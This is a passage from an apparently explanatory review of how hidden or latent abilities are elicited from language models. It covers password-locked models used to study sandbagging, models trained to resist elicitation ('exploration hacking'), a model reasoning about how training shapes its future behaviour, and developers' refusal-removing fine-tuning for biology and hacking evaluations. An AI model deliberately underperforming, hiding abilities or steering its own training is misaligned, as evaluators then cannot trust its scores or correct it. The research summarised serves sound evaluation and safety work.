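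| Unsupported | It has no route to the behaviour | New data or a different learning process |

Li and Liu give multi-step tool use as an example of barrier-crossing discovery, which would make the agent's gain on the dependent searches a case of creation. But the untrained agent had the same tool and the same number of rounds, and it solved 77 of the 100 questions. Training left the search procedure unchanged and made some uses of it more likely, which fits tail reweighting better. The five questions that the agent solved only after training could fit either regime, and deciding between them would require giving the untrained agent many more attempts at those questions. Li and Liu propose the right measurement, but the kind of task does not determine the regime. Their scheme also comes from a position paper that has no experiments of its own.

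In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) instead proposes predicting the result of reinforcement learning from two measurements of the starting model. Full-solution support is how often the model completes the whole task within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each component skill when told which one to use, scored by the least reliable skill. If both are high, training should amplify what the model already does. If only coverage is high, the difficulty lies in combining the skills. If both are low, the model probably needs other training first. High support with low coverage suggests a measurement error, since the model completes the task but apparently can't perform its components.

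To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 72941 gives 29417 and then 59417. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then applied the same GRPO procedure to each. The table shows pass@1 before and after GRPO, averaged over three runs:

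| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Gemma-3-1B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |

The third row shows that knowing the parts is not enough for a model to improve. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly, and none solved a test problem in 64 attempts, but only Gemma improved. According to the training records, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before GRPO. Those rare successes were apparently enough for learning to begin.

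Support predicted the outcomes better than coverage did. Models trained on F and 300 combinations scored almost zero on G by itself, yet they used G inside complete solutions and improved with GRPO. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that coverage adds predictive power beyond support. But support predicted Gemma's success only when measured on the training problems, not on the test problems.

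The chains in *Select and Improve* fit this pattern. The model had the component skills with or without the two-part examples, so coverage alone would predict the same result in both cases. But reinforcement learning helped only after those examples, as one would expect if the examples made the first rewarded chains possible. Measuring how often each model completed a three-part chain before reinforcement learning began would be the decisive check.

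### Elicitation, recombination and teaching

These experiments suggest a third category, recombination, between elicitation and teaching. In recombination, training makes a model join skills it already has into a procedure that it could not previously carry out within a realistic number of attempts. This fits neither existing category well, because the model already had much of the procedure but could not realistically complete it. Measuring the information absorbed, as EDL does, cannot determine which category applies.

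A gain is best called elicitation when the starting model already completes the task within a stated number of attempts and training mainly makes it succeed more often. The evidence should include results from the starting model with a suitable prompt, a reliable grading program and enough attempts to detect rare successes. Most of the improvement from one-example training on mathematics fits this description, and much of the search agents' improvement may too.

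To classify a gain as recombination, researchers need to show that the starting model can perform each component but fails at the whole within the budget. The trained model should also succeed on combinations it did not practise, because otherwise it may have memorised a particular sequence. Yuan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions.

Calling a gain teaching requires evidence that the model lacked a component and that training supplied it. The missing component can come from someone else's solutions, as it did when Qu's models learned to use G from the 300 combinations. It can also come from rewards alone, as AlphaZero's chess did, but then the learner needs some way to reach its first useful successes. Qu's models that knew only F had no way to do so, and all three stayed at zero after reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues' teacher could have supplied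 missing knowledge, but nobody tested the component skills before training, so the gains in that study could belong to any of the three categories.

The number of attempts sampled can change how an improvement is classified, even when the training is the same. With 64 attempts per test problem, Gemma's improvement after learning F and G separately looks like recombination. But the training records contain successes on six problems in 128,000 total attempts, so someone willing to sample that much could reasonably call it elicitation.

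## Recovering abilities that were hidden on purpose

When training raises a model's score by 30 points, researchers usually can't tell whether it brought out all the ability that ordinary testing missed. When training fails, the model may have lacked the ability, or the method may have been too weak. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. A password-locked model does a task well if the prompt contains a certain password and badly otherwise. Its score with the password is the target for an elicitation method that works without it, so experimenters can tell whether the method has succeeded, as Krasheninnikov (2024) explained in a talk, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*.

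The share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 40% after fine-tuning, the recovery is 75%.

*Password-locked models*, an early post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave two reasons to study such models. The first was to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying", a behaviour now usually called sandbagging. The second was to learn how well a developer could hide what its models can do. Experiments so far mostly address sandbagging. In a later discussion post, Roger and Greenblatt say their results have little bearing on dishonest developers, who could probably rig the fine-tuning too.

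### How the lock works

The main study is Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They made the lock by supervised fine-tuning. When the prompt contained the password, the model learned to imitate good answers. When it did not, the model learned to imitate a much weaker model, which made a real attempt at each problem but usually did poorly. They did this for four realistic tasks:

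| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder, 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math, 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining the error in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder, 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

A fifth, artificial task used much smaller models. For the four realistic tasks, the researchers used separate problems for locking, elicitation and testing, so a model could not score well just by memorising answers from elicitation.

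Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. This definition is narrower than "latent capability" as used so far, because it excludes abilities that only training can bring out.

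### A handful of correct answers

The researchers first tried to unlock the models by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were little better than four. Krasheninnikov reports that eight demonstrations were enough to recover most of the hidden performance on MATH. As in one-example training, the model made many passes over very little data, but here it saw complete solutions.

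Recovering the hidden ability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorise. The correct letter gives 2 bits of information to a model that is guessing among four options. The MMLU prompt also included one correctly answered question, but the model stayed locked, so a tester who relied on that prompt would have missed the ability.

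The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often scored far below their level with the password, however many demonstrations they trained on. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, this weakens the conclusions one can draw from evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

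On the error-explanation task, training on even good reference answers left a large gap between the model's recovered and hidden performance. The model had learned its hidden skill partly through reinforcement learning, which had made it better than imitating those answers could. Training on demonstrations from the strong model itself closed the gap. Evaluators who can't produce answers as good as a model's best may therefore underestimate it.

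#### Unlocking one subject with another

Unlocking also extended to kinds of problems that weren't in the demonstrations. The researchers trained a locked model on 512 answers from one subject or difficulty level and tested it on the others. In mathematics, this worked as well as training on the full range of problems. On MMLU it usually worked well too, though the result depended on the subject. When a model had locks on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also helped unlock the other.

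The same thing happened when each subject had its own password, which is more surprising because the model could have treated the locks as unrelated. However, these models did better without the passwords and worse with them than models with a single lock, so weaker locks may partly explain why they were easy to unlock.

### Elicitation from a grade alone

Evaluators may be able to recognise a good answer even when they can't write one, so Greenblatt and colleagues tried methods that use only a grade of 1 or 0. In expert iteration, a locked model writes 640 answers per round and then trains on 64 of the best. A full run used about 32,000 graded attempts. In iterated DPO, the model writes two answers to each problem, and training makes the better one more likely. A full run of this method used about 26,000.

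Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and error explanation. They did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and almost never solved a MATH problem, which left few correct answers to reinforce. Krasheninnikov reports much better results when the locked model imitated the larger Pythia-7B. Reinforcement learning could not unlock models built to write random tokens when not given the password.

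In this comparison, the hidden ability stays roughly the same and only the visible behaviour changes. The success of reinforcement learning therefore depends on how badly a model performs before training as well as on what it could do. Thousands of graded attempts can fail to recover the same mathematics ability that eight demonstrations mostly recovered. Training on a few demonstrations of middling quality before reinforcement learning often led to a high score sooner than reinforcement learning alone.

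### Harder locks and edits to activations

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's parameters, so it is useful to know whether less invasive methods can also recover hidden abilities. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. The study used ordinary password-locked models and a new type that is harder to unlock because it builds on circuit-breaking, a training method that diverts a model's activations away from the ability.

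On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both types of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the harder type. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. Their success with prompting does not contradict the MMLU result above, because the two groups used different locks and prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, so their experiments are a poor test of how well prompting can work.

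The verdict on steering has since changed. The usual form of steering adds a fixed amount to the activations along some direction. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead set the activations' position along that direction to the value found when the model performs honestly:

h → h − (hᵀv)v + t*v

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the direction that separates locked from unlocked behaviour, and t* is the honest value. The first subtraction removes the current position along v, and the last term puts t* in its place.

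In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden ability, because zero is still below that point. Le and colleagues think ordinary steering failed for the same reason. Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, their method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% on two models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third.

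The method needs examples of the model performing honestly, which is a serious limitation for evaluators. For the password-locked models, these came from running the model with the password. Two to five pairs of honest and locked examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found on school science questions also unlocked answers on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. An evaluator might therefore be able to use honest examples from a harmless task, but only if the same mechanism suppresses both abilities. Directions did not transfer between models prompted to underperform and models fine-tuned to do so. The method also failed on circuit-broken models, where later layers undid the edit, and it was unreliable for programming on a general-purpose model.

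### One demonstration and the problem of false alarms

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and a second team, the auditors, had to identify the underperforming ones. In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. For each evaluation, they chose a problem that was hard for the model under test and took one successful solution from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. They trained the model on that solution for many passes and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation.

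Training on one correct demonstration fully unlocked both password-locked models on the task in question. The auditors identified the first, Cedar, this way, and its score after training was always higher than its score with the password. The second, Oak, underperformed only on a test of hacking skills that required tools, and the auditors missed it because they ran out of time to set up training on such tasks. A later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 points.

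Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so the recovery formula gives about 270%. At least 22 of the 35 points must have come from something other than removing the lock. The demonstration may have shown the model how to use the tools, or brought out ability that the password did not. Choosing the best version by its test score would also inflate the gain somewhat. The score with the password is a known target, but it may not be the model's limit.

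Models with no lock improved too, which caused false alarms. One demonstration raised the score of Baobab, an unlocked model, by 10 points on the science test GPQA, and the auditors still believed it was sandbagging. An ordinary Llama model they used for comparison also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Most models reached almost 100% at tic-tac-toe, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The auditors classified only two of the five models correctly in this phase.

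These false alarms matter only if an evaluator wants to know why a score was low. To measure what Baobab can do, the evaluator should count the 10 points whether or not anyone had hidden them. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging but are more doubtful about using it for detection.

The audit also found that unlocking one task does not always unlock another. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and one demonstration from GPQA raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak was locked only on the hacking test, and a demonstration from the reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points but did not change its hacking score. In the earlier experiments, unlocking did spread between subjects with separate passwords, but the demonstrations came from a subject that was itself locked. Oak was not holding back on the reasoning problems,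 so training on them probably left its lock in place. An evaluator therefore cannot safely assume that training on harmless problems will reveal a narrowly hidden ability.

### Deliberate locks and natural failures

The main objection to these experiments is that a lock added by light fine-tuning may be easier to remove than whatever keeps an ordinary model from showing an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this themselves, since earlier research had found that fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially. In one of their checks, they trained the locked models on more of the weak model's poor answers, which should have taught them nothing useful, yet scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that these locks are somewhat fragile.

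They also trained small models from scratch on the artificial task to find out how much the type of lock matters. Each problem gives four digits and a list of functions to apply in order, and the weak answers skip half of the 32 functions. Some models learned the task properly first and acquired the lock through fine-tuning, while others had the lock throughout their training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score, which was still a small number, so the deeper lock was only somewhat harder to remove. The models had only 18 million parameters, and the result may not carry over to large ones.

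A further check used a change of language and notation instead of a password. The model learned to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it, even though the locking data contained no good answers in Spanish. This setup is closer to a natural failure, since ordinary models also do worse with unfamiliar prompts and formats.

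The researchers concede that a password-locked model also differs in having practised giving good answers, which may make those answers unusually easy to bring out. Roger and Greenblatt still expect elicitation to be fairly easy for models that sandbag strategically. They think 100 ideal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the gap on a task as narrow as competition mathematics, partly because more capable models generally learn from fewer examples. They are less confident about reinforcement learning, because such a model might influence what it learns from its own attempts. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the suppressed abilities. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3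 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape later models, apparently to protect goals that it believed its developers shared.

Roger and Greenblatt consider password-locked models a useful check for accidental failures, but think they don't represent those failures well. Qu's experiments on combining skills suggest this is because a locked model has already practised the whole procedure, so elicitation only has to select it, whereas Qu's models knew the separate operations but still had to learn to combine them. Success on password-locked models is therefore only a minimum standard for an elicitation method, though a method that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere.

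## How dangerous-capability evaluations elicit abilities, and what fine-tuning has added

Developers who test a new model for dangerous abilities don't know what it would score if those abilities were fully brought out. They have to decide how much effort to put into eliciting them, then judge from the result whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how this works. A system card is a developer's report on safety and capabilities, released with a new model. Fable is the general release, and Mythos is the version without its safeguards.

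A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the few specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

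Nobody can safely test either ability directly, so evaluators use proxy tasks. According to Shah and colleagues, evaluators at Google DeepMind choose tasks that represent the dangerous ability and set a score on them that corresponds to the threshold. Anthropic's proxies included virology questions and a biological sequence design task that 57 people had also attempted. In other exercises, experts worked through dangerous scenarios with the model.

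A model that refuses a question scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. For tasks that provoke refusals, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" copy of the model, saved earlier in training and without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. This copy still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

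In the next step, elicitation, the experts used a copy of the model that could reason at length, search the web and use research tools. They then scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The experts may have set it different problems or applied different standards, but skill in using the model probably matters too. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful answers.

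In a separate exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher on average than the three without, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Every team had the model, so the comparison doesn't measure how much it contributed. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which is the only evidence of its contribution.

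Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches the first threshold, so it treated the model as if it does and applied the corresponding safeguards. It concluded that the model does not reach the second, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to some advanced biology abilities.

Good elicitation matters much more for the second conclusion than for the first. If a developer already assumes that a model is dangerous and protects it, a test that underestimates the model's abilities changes little. As MCNAIR notes in a review of the decision, this is why Anthropic's assessment concentrated on whether the model could replace or speed up expert researchers. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish between arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause harm, which depends on capability tests,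 and arguing that its safeguards work, which depends on attempts to break them.

### Levels of elicitation

The simplest way to elicit an ability is to write a better prompt, for instance one with worked examples. Evaluators can also let the model make repeated attempts and select the best. They can give it tools, such as a web browser, and scaffolding, which is software that runs the model in a loop, keeps its notes and gives it the results of its actions. Last, they can train the model further, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, which usually takes the most computation.

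An early attempt to compare such methods came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the original model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that scores equally well without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so the gain from the tools on those tests was more than 20.

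The table shows some of their estimates. The last two columns give the one-off computation for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training computation, and the computation needed to run the improved model, relative to the original model.

| Level | Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
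| Prompting | A request to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Repeated attempts | A trained checker picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Tools | Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Scaffolding | An agent that keeps notes and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
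| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 across several tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning | Human examples, then rewards based on human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The levels overlap, since the browser and the checker both needed some fine-tuning. They can also add to one another. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of more than 67 on mathematics tests, and taking a vote over many of the resulting model's answers raised it to more than 2,000.

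Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A large gain on one task is also weak evidence of gains on others, as the last row of the table shows. The estimates suggest that cheap changes to a finished model could improve it as much as a great deal of extra training would. They are a poor guide to what the same changes would add today, because developers now train models to reason and use tools before release, so the starting score already includes much of the benefit.

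Small shortfalls in elicitation can also compound. *Frontier Lag* considers nine aspects of a test, such as its prompt, tools and scaffolding. If each preserved 95% of a model's performance and their effects were independent, the test would show 63% of what the model can do. At 90% each, it would show 39%. These figures are only illustrative, because real effects are not independent. For example, a model that can reason for longer may need less scaffolding. *Frontier Lag* also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version on certain agent tasks.

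Because people may find better methods after a model's release, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that the developer would introduce safeguards while the model's measured ability was still somewhat below the level considered dangerous. The size of the buffer would depend on how much improvements after release could add to that ability, which is hard to know in advance.

### Training gpt-oss for biology and hacking

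In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. After the release, OpenAI could not withdraw the models or prevent people from retraining them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried beforehand to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They called the method malicious fine-tuning.

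They imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised training data, and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, so the attacker's budget could be similar to the cost of the computing used to train the model. Such a budget would be far above the 1% of training cost that Davidson and colleagues considered typical for fine-tuning.

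#### What the training involved

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same.

For biology, the researchers continued reinforcement learning with a web browser and a mixture of specialist question sets. They added practice problems on spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, because the model had trailed human experts most on that task in earlier tests. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a planted weakness. The model had a command line and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

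They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a model that OpenAI offered only as a service. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", its threshold for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats.

#### Biology results

Training raised the model's scores substantially on many of the biology tests. The largest change was on long-answer questions about biological threats. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version passed the experts' 20%. This table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts and other models on OpenAI's four main tests:

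| Test | Experts' reference score (%) | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | 20 | Higher | Below o3, about level with the open models |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80 | Lower | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54 | Lower | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
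| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4 | Lower | Below o3, above the open models |

On four further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. The elicitation gap is therefore very large when measured from the released model on questions it refused, but it would be much smaller if measured from a version that already complied and could browse. A refusal lowers a score much as the missing answer boxes did in mathematics.

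The researchers also tried asking the biology model each question several times and taking its most common answer. This brought no further improvement.

#### Hacking results

Fine-tuning added little to the model's hacking performance. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and remained three percentage points below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where a model had to combine several steps into a complete attack, every model scored zero without help. The paper implies that some models succeeded when given hints, but the model card states that none did.

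The two changes that had helped most in biology could not do the same for hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It also made little use of the browser. Even after training, it did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up helpful information in only 4%. Most of its failures came from mismanaging its time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

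Wallace and colleagues then tried other methods, but none added more than four percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model did not help, even when the solutions were reworded in gpt-oss's own style. Letting the model propose several actions at each step and choose among them helped only slightly.

Repeated attempts offered more, at a price. To estimate how many an attacker would need, the researchers fitted this curve to the hacking results:

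pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for attempts at the same problem failing together. With α = 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. With α = 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

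These modest gains fit the evidence from mathematics, where training on one problem helped a base model far more than it helped the version Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use, so the model probably already showed much of what such training can easily bring out.

#### How close this came to the worst case

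Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have elicited everything the model could do. Their training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Other researchers had improved results with more elaborate scaffolding, such as agents that delegate work to other agents.

Reinforcement learning may not supply knowledge that a model missed in pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but an attacker could restore this material through further pretraining. To see whether that might help, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed similarly in biology. This suggests that restoring the data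 would bring no easy gain, but the models may differ in other ways, and the researchers did not try the extra pretraining.

Outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio, examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked highly urgent. The changes included a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and experiments with stronger scaffolding.

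#### The release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI also considered how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues judged the additional risk to be small.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably underestimated what attackers could already do. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but it also means that the total danger from open models may have been greater than the scores suggested.

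The result also depended on the timing of the comparison. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 appeared during testing. These newer models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which strengthened the case for release. But if every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, open models can pass a dangerous level in a series of small steps. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

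### What developers and evaluators do

OpenAI's model card also mentions tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a model whose parameters the company does not release. OpenAI has also used reinforcement learning to remove refusals from other models, including ChatGPT agent. Removing refusals lets testers see what a model will do when it cooperates, while training on biology or hacking tasks may make it better at them. If a report mentions only a "helpful-only" model, the testers removed its refusals but may not have trained it on such tasks.

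For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic's September 2026 card lists expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, a planning exercise and automated tests, but not fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. Its evaluators relied instead on prompts, tools, long reasoning and expert users. These may bring out more than a small fine-tuning run would from a model that its developer has already trained extensively. The gpt-oss results make that plausible for hacking, but they come from a different and much older model.

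Google DeepMind's standard for elicitation is the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but Shah and colleagues do not specify how much elicitation that requires. They also warn that a real attacker may try harder than the company's testers. When DeepMind tests its safeguards, it compensates by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or weaker defences. Elicitation before a capability test could do the same, for example by giving evaluators better training data than an attacker is likely to have.

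Many developers intend to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this aim, full elicitation, as a feature that companies' policies share. A November 2025 safety framework that METR (2025) has put online goes further and requires "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques". Such wording still leaves the evaluator to decide whether good tools are enough or the model also needs further training.

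The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, places a similar duty on developers that sign it. It calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what people misusing the model could realistically do. This comparison makes the duty more concrete, but evaluators still have to estimate those people's skills and budgets.

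Government evaluators use fine-tuning in at least some of their research, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its sandbagging audit. According to *Frontier Lag*, the institute treats each benchmark result as a snapshot and looks for trends across models and elicitation methods.

The recommendations are stricter for models that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It asks developers to consider every version that other people might make, because besides fine-tuning a model, they can edit its parameters directly, merge it with other models or steer its activations. It argues that ordinary tests of the released model give only a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues' study remains a useful example of testing under adversarial fine-tuning, but it covered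 only some of these changes.

### What published studies report

Outside developers' own reports, readers often cannot tell how much elicitation a study used. *Frontier Lag*, which first appeared in May 2026, examined academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning, along with some from other fields. It began with 112,303 papers, used a language model to identify 18,574 that met its criteria, and obtained the full text of 4,766.

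Many current models can run with extended reasoning on or off, and this setting can change their scores considerably. Of 524 full-text papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 111 (21.2%) reported which setting they had used. In abstracts, the share was 2.2%. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test, which matters because companies may change the model behind a product's name.

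The papers also tended to test older or weaker models. *Frontier Lag* measured how far the tested models trailed the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, so *Frontier Lag* usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated a date and had a usable score, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

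Despite these limits, an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Doctors, lawyers or policymakers can then be told that "AI" cannot do a task when the study found only that an older model failed at it without tools or extended reasoning.

The audit did not cover developers' dangerous-capability evaluations, so its figures should not be applied to them. It also measured what the papers reported, which may differ from what the researchers did. A study that omits the reasoning setting may still have used the best one. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist that would require authors to give the exact model version, the test date, and the reasoning, tool and scaffolding settings. With those details, another researcher could repeat a test with stronger elicitation and see whether the result changes.

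## What a score without fine-tuning can rule out

When a developer reports a low score on a dangerous task and says that it did not fine-tune the model, readers still have to decide what the score rules out. The results of one-example training suggest an argument for caution:

1. A little fine-tuning can raise a model's score sharply.
2. The evaluators did not fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.
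3. Someone who wants to misuse the model will be able to fine-tune it.

So a score below the capability threshold does not show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

Fine-tuning has sharply raised some models' scores, so a low score without it does not prove that a model lacks an ability, although the model may indeed lack it. If those gains were reason enough to dismiss a low score, developers could never trust one. To doubt a particular score, evaluators need some reason to expect a large gain for that model on that task. The best evidence of large gains comes from small models doing mathematics. Those results may not carry over to dangerous tasks, which may have answers that are hard to check or require knowledge that the model lacks. The models that developers test today have also had far more reinforcement learning than those small models, so they may have less to gain from fine-tuning.

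### Grading answers to dangerous tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade attempts, and hacking tasks often have one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) notes that programs can score capture-the-flag challenges quickly, and that evaluators can usually turn even multi-step attacks into such challenges.

Biology is harder because a laboratory procedure may take weeks to test, and an attacker may have no safe way to do it. They could instead train the model on specialist questions with known answers, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, or have another model judge its written plans.

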